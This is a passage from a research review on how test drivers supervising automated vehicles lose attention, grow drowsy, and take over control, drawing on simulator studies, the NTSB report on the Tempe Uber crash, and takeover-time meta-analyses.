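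The largest recent synthesis, Vasta and Biondi's *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (2025), pooled 41 studies (19 on the road and 22 in simulators) with 1,482 participants. It found no overall difference in mental workload between manual and partially automated driving, but people were more likely to look away from the road or do something else when the automation was on. The analysis compared the two modes and excluded studies of automated driving alone, so it can't show whether attention fell as a drive went on.

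### Passive fatigue and sleepiness

A driver with too little to do, such as one supervising a reliable vehicle on an empty road, can develop passive fatigue. *Comparative Prefrontal Multimodal Physiological Signatures Under Active- and Passive-Fatigue-Inducing Simulated Driving Paradigms*, published in 2026, contrasts passive fatigue with active fatigue, which comes from continuous effort and frequent responses. Sleep-related fatigue comes from too little sleep or an unfavourable time of day. A more interesting task may relieve passive fatigue, but it can't replace lost sleep.

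The three are hard to separate in practice. *Beyond the time-on-task*, which covers simulated and real driving, points out that there is no established standard for checking how fatigued a person is at a given moment. Researchers often assume that people are tired by the end of a long task, which is a problem when a study is meant to test whether they are.

People's beliefs about their duties also affect how drowsy they become. Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023), in *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, took 23 adults round a test track near Stuttgart in a prototype Volkswagen Golf. Each person spent 17 minutes driving by hand, 17 supervising it as a Level 2 car, and 17 in it as a Level 3 car. For Level 2, the researchers told participants to watch constantly and intervene if the system failed. For Level 3, they said the car would alert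 them in advance if they needed to take over.

People were sleepier in the Level 3 ride than when driving by hand, by about 0.8 points on a nine-point scale, and EEG recordings also showed more sleepiness. They found Level 3 less demanding than either of the other rides. Sleepiness in the Level 2 ride did not differ reliably from manual driving. A test driver's instructions are much closer to those for Level 2, so the study gives little reason to think that supervising makes a test driver drowsy within 17 minutes. It does suggest that drowsiness is a risk if the driver begins to count on a warning.

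In a simulator experiment with 60 drivers, people tired sooner when the car drove itself than when they drove by hand. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Monotony Promotes Sleepiness in Self-Driving Vehicles* describes the experiment, by Vogelpohl and colleagues. Trained observers watched each person for one minute in every five, looking for slow blinks, yawns and nodding. Among people who had slept five hours or less, half of those in the automated car were moderately tired after 20 minutes. Those driving by hand took 45 to 50 minutes to reach that state. Well-rested people in the automated car showed medium to high fatigue within 35 minutes, while well-rested manual drivers showed almost none in an hour.

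In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues (2021) at NASA investigated whether supervising makes people sleepy or reveals sleepiness that is already there. They tested 59 ordinary drivers in three simulator experiments. Participants kept to their normal sleep habits, averaging about six hours a night. During one daytime visit, each person did two drives of about 48 minutes on a monotonous country road, one by hand and one supervising, in random order. They kept both hands on the wheel and pressed a button at every road sign on the right, so they had something to do even while supervising.

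Electrodes picked up slow rolling eye movements, which occur as a person drifts from waking towards sleep. After each drive, participants rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9 and took a five-minute reaction test, in which any response slower than half a second counted as a lapse. The averages were:

| Experiment | Drive | Slow eye movements | Sleepiness | Lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supervising | 14.5 | 6.9 | 2.3 |
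| 1 | Manual | 5.0 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Supervising | 6.9 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| 2 | Manual | 0.8 | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| 3, with music | Supervising | 5.8 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| 3, with music | Manual | 0.8 | 4.7 | 0.8 |

The same people did both drives on the same day, so they were equally short of sleep for each. Flynn-Evans and colleagues therefore argue that steering and braking had masked sleepiness that became apparent when people supervised. In the second experiment, people who usually slept less had more slow eye movements while supervising, but not while driving by hand. The first experiment showed a similar but non-significant trend, and the third showed no relationship. NASA's public summary says that the effects were stronger in more sleep-deprived people, but the evidence for this comes mainly from the second experiment.

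Reactions in the second experiment were on average 22 milliseconds slower after supervising. The researchers compare a slowing of 15 milliseconds to the effect of 0.5 grams of alcohol per litre of blood, but alcohol does much more to a driver than slow reactions. At 40 mph, a vehicle covers only about 40 cm in 22 milliseconds. The lapses and the signs of drifting towards sleep are more worrying, because a driver who nods off can miss a hazard completely. Nobody had to take over in this experiment, so it doesn't show how often drivers would miss one.

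A test driver may drive to work without feeling tired and then become sleepy during the first hour of supervising, so an employer who asks drivers at the start of a shift whether they feel alert may not identify those at risk.

### People acting as safety drivers in Sydney

Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023) studied a task closer to the test driver's actual job in *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*. Seven people took turns acting as safety drivers in an electric research vehicle on city streets. Six did three laps of the route and one did seven, making 25 laps in all.

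An infrared camera recorded which way the driver's head was pointing, while the vehicle's sensors located nearby vehicles and pedestrians. Software calculated what share of these objects the driver had faced, counting those slightly off to the side as half. The analysis concentrated on a T-junction where the vehicle turned into a busy street. A clustering program sorted the laps into "regular" and "low" attention groups.

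All seven people showed regular attention on their first lap. Four showed low attention on the second lap, and three did on the third. Two people stayed at regular throughout, one dropped and never recovered, and the other four dropped and recovered at least once. If each person's results were randomly shuffled among their own laps, all seven first laps would be regular only about 3% of the time. So the difference between the first lap and the later ones is probably not due to chance, but there is no sign of a steady decline.

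Gerling Konrad and colleagues attribute the drop to growing confidence in the vehicle. But by the second lap the drivers also knew the junction and had less reason to turn towards parked cars, which the software counted the same as moving ones. The camera missed glances made without turning the head. The clustering divides laps into two groups by comparing them only with one another, so it will produce a "low" group even if everyone is watching well enough. The researchers did not measure fatigue or takeover times, so it is unknown whether low-scoring drivers would have reacted late to a mistake by the vehicle.

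## Where does attention go: mind wandering and phone use?

An employer can ban phones and film test drivers' eyes to discourage them from looking away from the road. Mind wandering is harder to police because drivers can keep their eyes on the road while their thoughts drift, often without realizing it.

### How researchers catch a wandering mind

Researchers measure mind wandering mostly by asking participants about it. In the self-caught method, participants report whenever they notice that their thoughts have drifted, so the method misses episodes they don't notice. In the probe method, a tone or question interrupts participants at unpredictable moments, and they report what they were thinking about just before it. Probes also catch unnoticed episodes, but they disrupt the task and may bring participants' attention back to it.

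In *Detecting and Quantifying Mind Wandering during Simulated Driving*, Baldwin, Roberts and colleagues (2017) had nine people aged 18 to 29 drive a simulator by hand. On each of five days, participants drove an empty, mostly straight motorway for 20 minutes, did the digit test described earlier, and then drove the same road back. A probe tone sounded every minute or so, and at 70% of the tones people said their minds had been wandering. About a third of those times, they hadn't realised it until they heard the tone.

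A study of nine people on a deliberately monotonous road can't establish how often minds wander in general. But the rate was nearly as high among eleven women on their real commutes, who reported mind wandering in 63% of 587 samples and were actively focused on driving in at most a fifth.

Baldwin and colleagues also found a stronger alpha rhythm in people's EEG in the ten seconds before they reported mind wandering. This brain wave tends to strengthen when attention turns inwards. People's P3 brain response to the tone was weaker, but an earlier response to it did not change. They apparently still heard the tone but gave it less attention.

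People whose minds were wandering made fewer steering corrections and kept the car closer to the centre of the lane than people who were concentrating, so smooth driving is poor evidence that a driver is paying attention. *Automatic detection of mind wandering in a simulated driving task* examined whether a computer could recognise mind wandering from driving behaviour, using 40 people who followed another car at a distance of 20 metres. This method is of little use to a company testing prototypes, because its test drivers aren't steering.

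### Does automation make the mind wander more?

The evidence is mixed on whether automation increases mind wandering. *The Effects of Vehicle Automation on Driver Engagement* compared driving by hand with using adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance while the driver steers. Participants drove the same public route with and without the system. When probed, they reported no more mind wandering with it on, and women reported less. Participants also tended to be more physiologically aroused with it on. But they still had to steer, which gave them more to do than a test driver has, so the result may not extend to supervising a self-driving vehicle.

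Laboratory work on monitoring comes closer to that situation. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that the reliability of an automated system didn't affect how often people's minds wandered while they monitored it. If the same is true on the road, a company can't rely on a prototype's frequent errors to keep its driver's mind from wandering, though the errors might still draw attention back when they happen. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) reviewed mind wandering and the out-of-the-loop problem together in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, since a person whose mind is wandering isn't following what the automation is doing.

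In *Bears in our midst*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, people drove on real roads and encountered a vehicle carrying an oversized pink teddy bear. They were then tested on what they remembered of it. Among people already familiar with partial automation, those who drove with it on remembered the bear better than those who drove with it off. Among people new to it, those who drove with it on remembered the bear less well. People who looked around more widely also tended to remember the bear better, as did those whose minds wandered more.

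So drivers whose minds wander can still notice their surroundings. Perhaps the people who noticed the bear had spare attention, which they divided between the surroundings and their own thoughts. But remembering a bear afterwards is much easier than recognising within two seconds that the vehicle isn't going to brake.

### What it does to hazard response

The best-known evidence on crashes concerns manual driving. Medical Xpress (2012) reported a *BMJ* study that compared 453 drivers whom researchers judged responsible for their crash with 502 judged not responsible. Intense mind wandering had affected 17% of the responsible drivers and 9% of the others, so its odds were a little over twice as high in the responsible group. The association remained after adjustment for other factors. *The distracted mind on the wheel* also studied crash responsibility and pointed to a combination of a general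 tendency to mind wander and acutely disturbing thoughts.

Neither study was an experiment, and a person who has just caused a crash may search their memory for an explanation. The word "intense" also matters, because ordinary mind wandering is so common that it must occur on many uneventful journeys.

In a series of simulator experiments, again with manual driving, mind wandering was associated with shorter following distances and smaller safety margins when people had to brake. It became more frequent on longer drives before levelling off. It was also rarer on visually busy roads, which suggests that a test driver's mind is more likely to wander on an empty motorway than in a city centre.

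Burdett (2018), in *Mind wandering during everyday driving*, argues, by contrast, that mind wandering is a normal part of safe driving and isn't intrinsically dangerous. In this view, an unconscious monitoring process handles most of the driving, and the driver's attention can return to the road when needed. That is plausible for a motorist on a familiar route, and it would explain why so much mind wandering leads to so few crashes.

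Experienced motorists can brake for a stopped van out of habit, even while their minds are elsewhere. Habit protects test drivers much less, because weeks of watching the prototype brake correctly have taught them to do nothing. To catch a silent failure, they have to notice that something expected hasn't happened, and a missing event is unlikely to grab their attention the way a flash of brake lights does.

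### Looking away and picking up the phone

Studies of where people look under partial automation conflict. In their pooled analysis, Vasta and Biondi found that drivers looked away more when using automation, but they also describe two earlier studies with somewhat reassuring results. In 2019, Gaspar and Carney observed slightly longer glances at the touchscreen when the automation was on, but no increase in the total time drivers looked away from the road. In 2020, Goncalves and colleagues found that drivers' gaze was just as concentrated on the road ahead as in manual driving.

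The length of each glance away from the road matters, and the total time spent looking away may not show it. Someone who looks away for 12 seconds in every minute might take twelve one-second glances or two six-second ones. At 40 mph, a vehicle travels 107 metres during a six-second glance.

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando and colleagues, 2021) used recordings from a long-term Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study that films people driving cars with advanced features. Drivers looked less at the road and more at things unrelated to driving in the moments before they switched Autopilot off than in the moments after. Some of that difference probably arises because people tend to take over when the road ahead needs their attention.

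IIHS and MIT researchers also followed 20 drivers for a month (Reagan et al., *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, 2021). They looked for signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone, adjusting the console or taking both hands off the wheel. Drivers using a Volvo's partial automation were more than twice as likely to show these signs at the end of the month as at the beginning. This increase is consistent with what happened among the commuters and the 29 drivers described in the previous section. However, these were private motorists, who had no supervisor and did not risk losing a job if they were inattentive.

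### The test driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's prototype automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A camera inside the vehicle filmed the test driver, and the US National Transportation Safety Board analysed the recording. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives an unusually full account of a professional test driver's attention during a shift.

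The driver seemed a reasonable choice. She had completed Uber's three-week training programme, had no disciplinary record, and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Investigators found no evidence of fatigue. She had driven this route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. She was alone in the car, as Uber had stopped sending a second crew member to log events from the passenger seat about five months before the crash.

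Before leaving the garage, the driver put her personal phone at the bottom of the centre console. According to records from a streaming service, her account streamed a television programme continuously from 9:16 p.m. to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. The SUV was moving for 31.5 of its 39 minutes on public roads, and for 34% of that time, nearly 11 minutes, she was looking down towards the console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a vehicle at 45 mph to travel more than half a kilometre. It came on the first of two loops, on the same section of road where the crash occurred about 23 minutes later.

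In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The final one began just before the system first detected the pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The driver looks down |
| 5.6 | The system detects the pedestrian, but never identifies her as one |
| 3.9 | The SUV comes out of a curve, with the pedestrian where an attentive driver would normally look |
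| About 2 | Last chance to stop in time with full braking |
| About 1 | The driver looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | The driver starts to steer |

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash. It was dark, but there were street lights and nothing blocked the view.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was switching out of automated mode, and she took control three seconds later. It gave no alert about the pedestrian until it was far too late. A driver who is watching a programme can still hear a chime, so a good record of responding to takeover requests is no evidence that someone will notice a failure that triggers no alert.

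The NTSB called the driver's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. Dozens of earlier runs on the same route could well have made her complacent. Her distraction doesn't look like the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention over time on a task, so a shorter shift would probably not have helped. The programme was already streaming when she reached the public road, and her longest glance came only about 15 minutes later.

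Uber banned phone use and could fire drivers for it. But supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the camera, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation, and the company couldn't document how often it checked. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's videos before the crash.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 test drivers on video breaking the phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. With so few checks, the true number must have been higher, by an unknown amount. These 18 cases are the best evidence that the Tempe driver's behaviour wasn't isolated. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the vehicle and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

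### What driver monitoring systems catch

A system of that kind would almost certainly have reacted to a 26-second look at the console, but it may miss less obvious inattention. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) tested driver monitoring systems in a small trial for a project on automated trucks. According to VTTI's *ADS Trucking CONOPS Final Report*, the systems flagged texting every time but never flagged mental arithmetic. A driver doing mental arithmetic may have good posture and keep their eyes on the road, just like a driver who is daydreaming.

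The systems also flagged mirror checks as distraction, even though checking mirrors is part of a test driver's work. A driver who wants to avoid alerts could learn to stare straight ahead.

On one test driver's 90-minute drive, the monitoring system produced 89 distraction alerts and 39 microsleep alerts (for lapses into sleep lasting a few seconds), or one alert every 42 seconds on average. The driver was unfit to supervise a truck if the microsleep alerts were correct, and had good reason to ignore the system if they were false. VTTI had no video to verify the alerts, so the drive shows the risk of relying on unchecked alert counts but reveals little about the driver.

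In a survey of Subaru owners whose cars had a driver-facing camera, 4% had turned the system off, mainly because it gave too many alerts and annoyed them. An employer can forbid test drivers to turn it off but can't make them take the alerts seriously.

Data from the vehicle can supplement a camera. NHTSA (2022), the US road-safety regulator, reported that such data could be used to detect impairment from distraction, drowsiness and alcohol, and to largely distinguish the three. Alerts that escalated in stages also improved drowsy drivers' lane keeping, at least briefly. However, lane keeping can't be used to judge a test driver while the prototype is steering.

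Newer camera research tries to capture more of the driver's body. *Driver-Net* (Rezaei and Azarmi, 2025) combined views from the front, the side and over the shoulder so that software could assess head direction, posture and hand position together. In recordings from a driving simulator at the University of Leeds, it classified drivers as ready or not ready to take over with up to 95.8% accuracy.

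Even at that accuracy, most of the system's alerts could be false. Suppose a test driver is ready 98% of the time and the software is right 95.8% of the time, whether or not the driver is ready. Out of 1,000 checks, it would catch about 19 of the 20 moments when the driver wasn't ready and wrongly flag about 41 of the other 980, so about two in three alerts would be false. That share would be higher for a more attentive driver, although a system could reduce it by waiting for several "not ready" readings in a row before it sounds an alert.

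Readiness to take over also depends on what is happening outside the car. In the simulator experiment reported in *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), the type of hazard affected takeovers more than whether the driver was holding a conversation or doing a memory task. A camera pointed only at the driver doesn't record the hazard.

Regulators are still promoting cameras and similar sensors. Rezaei and Azarmi explain that European Union rules required drowsiness and attention warnings in new vehicles from July 2024 and distraction warnings from July 2026.

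Eye movements may eventually help show whether a person with a steady gaze is paying attention. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, had 12 volunteers supervise a simplified aircraft autopilot on a screen for about 90 minutes. The volunteers had to judge changes the autopilot made, which came 8 to 92 seconds apart. They reacted more slowly after longer waits.

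Cameras recorded participants' eyes in the four seconds before each change. Participants explored the screen less both after a long wait and late in the session, but blinks, eyelid opening and the pattern of eye movements helped distinguish the two conditions. With a monitoring system that can make this distinction, an employer might learn whether a driver's attention has wandered from the task or the driver is becoming less alert.

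The eye data also predicted reaction times better than chance, but far less reliably than a safety system needs. Watching four numbers on a screen is much simpler than watching traffic, which gives a driver's eyes many more reasons to move. Ficarella and colleagues left out the trials in which volunteers gave no answer, about one in ten. Some of those may have been complete misses, the lapses that a company testing vehicles would most want a camera to predict.

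## How long does a takeover take, and what changes it?

After an urgent warning, drivers typically start to brake or steer within two or three seconds. When nothing is urgent, some take ten times as long, and without a warning, some never act. Most of this evidence comes from simulator experiments on people who were busy with another task, because researchers mainly wanted to help design Level 3 cars, whose drivers may look away until the car alerts them to take over. Test drivers are better prepared because they watch the road and keep their hands near the wheel, but prototypes often make errors without warning. Reaction times for professional test drivers come from road-test records instead.

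### From the warning to the first action

McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs*, reviewed 83 articles and described a takeover as several processes that happen in parallel. The driver moves their hands to the wheel and feet to the pedals while looking back at the road and working out what is wrong and what to do about it. The slowest process determines how long the takeover takes. For example, a driver who is eating may decide to swerve before finding somewhere to put the food.

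*"Take over!"* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) set the pattern for much later work. In a moving-base simulator, 32 BMW employees rode along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h while doing a visual search task on a screen. The researchers told them that the automation was flawless and that they needn't watch the road. After about 14 minutes, a tone and an icon signalled them to take over just as the vehicle ahead swerved, revealing a crash in their lane. Half had five seconds before they would hit the crashed vehicles, and half had seven. The researchers left out four people who had noticed the crash for themselves.

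They counted a response only when the driver turned the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal by more than 10%, and many later studies adopted these thresholds. The table shows their average times for these first actions. The times for the eyes and hands come from a study Gold and Bengler published in 2014, which used the same two warning times. All times are in seconds from the request.

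| Step | 5-second warning | 7-second warning |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes on the road | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Hands on the wheel | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| First braking | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| First steering | 2.3 | 3.7 |

Some researchers also measure how long drivers take to move their feet to the pedals. Drivers must do this before they can brake, so here their feet reached the pedals less than about two seconds after the shorter warning.

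The drivers with two more seconds of warning used much of the extra time before acting, braking about one second later than the others and steering 1.4 seconds later. Another 13 employees drove the same road by hand and came upon the same crash with no warning tone. Among these manual drivers, the four with usable data in the five-second group responded after 1.2 seconds on average. They were already looking at the road and holding the wheel, so the comparison shows the combined effect of automation and a distracting task, but it relies on only four manual drivers.

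Understanding is the hardest step to time. Schwarz, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, put 20 people in a large moving simulator at the University of Iowa and gave them trivia questions on a tablet. When a warning came five or ten seconds before an obstacle or other problem, they took control after 4.1 seconds on average. But they often took more than 20 seconds to return to watching the road ahead as much as usual. Schwarz and colleagues didn't try to measure understanding, but suggest that it probably takes at least as long as the return of normal gaze. Steering also took a while to settle, so drivers had only begun to recover when they first touched a pedal.

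### When there is no hurry

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long drivers take to resume control when there is no emergency, such as when a car is due to leave the motorway. They tested 26 people aged 20 to 52 in a simulator at 70 mph, with and without a reading task. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017), people took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, report that the median time was 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than in studies that put people under time pressure, depending on what else the drivers were doing.

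Drivers seem to wait because they have time to. Schwarz and colleagues also gave their drivers a 30-second warning before a motorway exit, in three increasingly insistent ten-second stages. One group took over after about 8 seconds, during the first stage. The largest group waited until about 22 seconds, just after the final stage began, and one person took nearly 32 seconds. Similarly, in an earlier test-track study for the US road-safety regulator, drivers took 17 seconds to respond to a staged alert with a countdown, but only 2.1 to 2.3 seconds to respond to an urgent one.

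A slow planned handover is therefore weak evidence of how fast the same driver would be in an emergency. A company that collects takeover times from its own fleet would need to separate planned takeovers from emergency ones, or its averages would mostly reflect the share that were planned.

### What makes drivers faster or slower

The largest synthesis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), covers 129 studies, with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times. Takeover time runs from the request, or from the start of the hazard if there was no request, to when the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Only five of the studies used a real car.

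The most useful results come from experiments that changed one condition and kept the rest the same:

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone or tablet | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something that isn't hand-held | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
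| Getting a request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

Like Gold and colleagues, McDonald and colleagues found that drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. They estimate that each extra second of warning adds about 0.27 seconds to the takeover, across warnings of 3 to 30 seconds. Motorists driving by hand delay their response by a similar amount when a collision with the vehicle ahead is further off. A longer takeover time isn't always worse, because the driver may be using the extra time to check the mirrors.

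Holding something slows a takeover because the driver has to find a place to put it down before reaching for the wheel. Gold and colleagues found no significant difference between a hand-held tablet and a screen in the console, but with 28 people they could easily have missed one. The time lost putting a phone down supports the ban on phones for test drivers, apart from any effect on attention, because it delays even a driver who looks up at once.

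In one analysis that McDonald and colleagues discuss, takeovers were slowest in medium traffic, at about 16 vehicles per kilometre. A driver can see immediately that the next lane is free on an empty road or occupied in dense traffic, but in medium traffic has to look and judge whether there is room.

Drivers take over much faster with practice, and most of the improvement comes on the first repetition. This is encouraging for test drivers' closed-course training, but it also means that many published averages underestimate how long drivers take when they are surprised. In 92 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the same people went through more than one condition, and by the second or third takeover they knew roughly what to expect.

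Time spent in automation affects takeover time much less than studies of long periods of monitoring might suggest. In an experiment described by McDonald and colleagues, drivers were slower to move their eyes after 20 minutes of automation than after 5, but their takeover times did not differ significantly. Three other experiments found no significant difference between alert drivers and drivers tired by the drive. Zhang and colleagues could not determine the effect of time in automation because too few studies reported how long it had been on.

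These results are consistent with the evidence that people miss more hazards as a drive goes on. A loud tone can bring back a driver's attention after it has drifted, so takeover times in tests that use a tone can still be normal.

Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model to separate the effects of factors that tend to occur together. For a typical urgent takeover from Level 3 or higher, with an audible warning and a visual task that isn't hand-held, it predicts 2.15 seconds. Changing only the level of automation to Level 2, where people are supposed to be watching, lowers the prediction to 1.62 seconds. This is the closest the analysis comes to a test driver's situation, but it isn't very close, because it still assumes a warning and something else to look at, and the analysis left out experiments that required people to keep a hand on the wheel.

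### The slow tail, in metres

Average takeover times hide the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Across the studies, Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread between drivers (a correlation of 0.82). They warn that crashes depend on rare, very slow responses, such as from a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their analysis can't show how much warning time would be safe. The published averages also leave out people who did not respond before the collision, so the true distribution has a longer tail of slow responses. In *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the University of Southampton advised designers to look at the whole range of times, based on Eriksson and Stanton's results.

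The slowest drivers can take much longer than average to take over. Suppose a group's takeover times average 2.5 seconds, with a standard deviation of one second, and follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow times, as human response times usually do. Half the drivers would take over within 2.3 seconds, but one in 20 would take more than 4.4 seconds and one in 100 more than 5.7.

The distance that the vehicle covers before the driver acts is its speed multiplied by the delay. The last column adds the distance needed to stop once the driver brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared:

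| Speed | 1 s delay | 2.5 s delay | 5.7 s delay | Braking to a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 11 m | 28 m | 64 m | 9 m |
| 40 mph (17.9 m/s) | 18 m | 45 m | 102 m | 23 m |
| 65 mph (29.1 m/s) | 29 m | 73 m | 166 m | 60 m |

At 40 mph, a driver who takes over in the average time needs 68 metres to stop, and the slowest one in a hundred needs at least 125 metres. At 65 mph, they need 133 metres and at least 226 metres. Holding a device adds 1.33 seconds to the takeover, during which the car travels another 15 metres at 25 mph or 39 metres at 65 mph.

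Lowering the speed compensates for a lot of human delay. At 25 mph, the slowest-responding driver in a hundred stops in 73 metres, only slightly more than the average driver needs at 40 mph. A company can lower its test speeds much more easily than it can eliminate its drivers' slowest responses.

### Judging more than speed

A fast takeover can still be a bad one, so recent experiments measure each takeover in several ways. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025), 57 drivers each took over nine times on a simulated motorway, with seven seconds left before a collision. The researchers varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task, and measured reaction times and the car's path. They also asked the drivers whether they had enough time, how worried they were about an accident and how satisfied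 they were with their performance.

Liang and colleagues then trained a machine-learning model to predict these scores in 466 usable takeovers. Drivers who were more aware of the situation responded faster, especially in their most reflexive reactions. The quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, the difference between what drivers can handle and what the situation demands of them. A driver who was watching may therefore grab the wheel promptly but handle the next few seconds poorly because they have too much to deal with at once.

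The experiment provides little evidence about long shifts, because each request came only 30 to 60 seconds after a session began. Liang and colleagues also excluded 16 takeovers in which the driver either acted before the request or forgot to press the button that switched modes. A takeover that starts before the request can't be used to measure reaction time, although acting early is often the best thing a test driver can do.

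Azimi and colleagues measured the car's movement and drivers' heart activity, skin conductance and blood flow at the front of the brain, and asked drivers to rate their own workload. Manoeuvres took longer and varied more when the hazard was a pedestrian than when it was a crash blocking the road. The bodily measures showed the effects of the added tasks less consistently. It may therefore be hard to tell from these measures alone whether a driver is ready, and a prototype's test crew can't assume that someone who copes well with stationary obstacles will cope equally well with pedestrians.

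### Why silent failures are harder

A takeover request gets the driver's attention and makes clear that the automation will not handle the situation. In a silent failure, the driver has to notice the problem and judge whether the automation will cope, while the time available to take over is already running out.

When researchers compared takeovers with and without a request within the same experiment, a request made people 0.58 seconds faster. This may understate the benefit, because people who never respond have no takeover time to count. Across all the averages that Zhang and colleagues collected, drivers took longer with a request (2.75 seconds) than without one (2.40 seconds). But the experiments without a request more often involved Level 2 automation, where drivers are supposed to watch the road, and less often gave people another task. The evidence is thin, since only 34 of the 520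 averages came from takeovers without a request.

McDonald and colleagues found few direct studies of silent failures, so they cite a 2014 simulator experiment by Merat and colleagues instead. In it, the automation switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds, and drivers needed roughly 10 to 15 seconds to resume control. That result is a fair guide to a test driver who is watching a phone, but too pessimistic for one who is watching the road. In another 2014 experiment, by Strand and colleagues, the automation stopped controlling the car's speed properly and gave no warning. After a complete failure, drivers using Level 2 automation more often reached the point where a crash was unavoidable than drivers using adaptive cruise control, who had been steering all along.

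### Seeing the obstacle and hitting it anyway

The most troubling result comes from drivers who did look. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on a Swedish test track with 106 drivers, 76 of whom faced an obstacle that the car would not avoid. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) examines the videos of those 76 drivers step by step.

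Each driver supervised a Volvo for 30 minutes as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. A person in the back seat simulated the automation. Sixty drivers received classroom training and the other 16 received written instructions. Both explained that the system had limits, including objects in the lane, and that the driver had to step in when needed. The car reminded drivers to watch the road if they looked away too long or too often. Thirty drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

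Then the car ahead changed lanes and revealed either a rubbish bag or an inflatable model of a stationary car. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. The drivers could have seen the object briefly from the top of a rise, about 11 seconds away, before the car ahead hid it again. When it reappeared, it was about 60 metres, or three seconds, away. By the braking figure used above, a driver who had missed the first glimpse had about 1.7 seconds to start braking to stop in time.

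Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the object. The crash rate was about the same whether or not drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel. Nearly all of those who crashed (95%) said afterwards they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise, and 77% said they hadn't realised they needed to act, or had realised too late.

Pipkorn and colleagues found that the drivers who crashed were generally later at every step, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking. Some never put their hands on the wheel. The model car surprised drivers sooner than the bag did, but they didn't steer any sooner. All the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle. But they gave that rating after crashing, when they had a reason to say they had trusted the car.

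Attention also mattered. About 70% of those who crashed had looked at the road ahead relatively little during the preceding half-hour. They were looking in the right place at the end, but they may have had a poorer sense of what the car could do. Expectation and inattention probably reinforce each other, and the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

Pipkorn and colleagues distinguish a system's stated limitations, such as being unable to detect a particular object, from silent failures in the strict sense, where the system doesn't work as intended. The difference matters to an engineer or a court, but in both cases the driver gets no warning. A test driver faces both, and is less likely to know the limits in advance because new software can change them.

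Half an hour of faultless driving was enough to outweigh explicit instructions for more than a quarter of these people. Test drivers may watch a mature prototype behave well for weeks, so a briefing before the shift probably isn't enough by itself. But they have usually seen it fail, on the road or in training, which gives them an advantage. The Oxfordshire trainer's rule to take over if in doubt also addresses the problem, because a driver who follows it can brake without first being certain that the vehicle won't.

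## What happens to the vehicle just after an abrupt takeover?

A driver who takes control within a second can still drift out of the lane, brake too hard for the traffic behind or steer into a vehicle they hadn't seen. In a 2009 study by Merat and Jamson, drivers responded immediately to the signal to take over but braked less effectively than in manual driving. Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, written for a British driverless-car project, attributes this to poorer awareness of the situation. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020) therefore counts a takeover as complete only when the driver is controlling the vehicle well, not when they first touch the controls.

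### Measuring control

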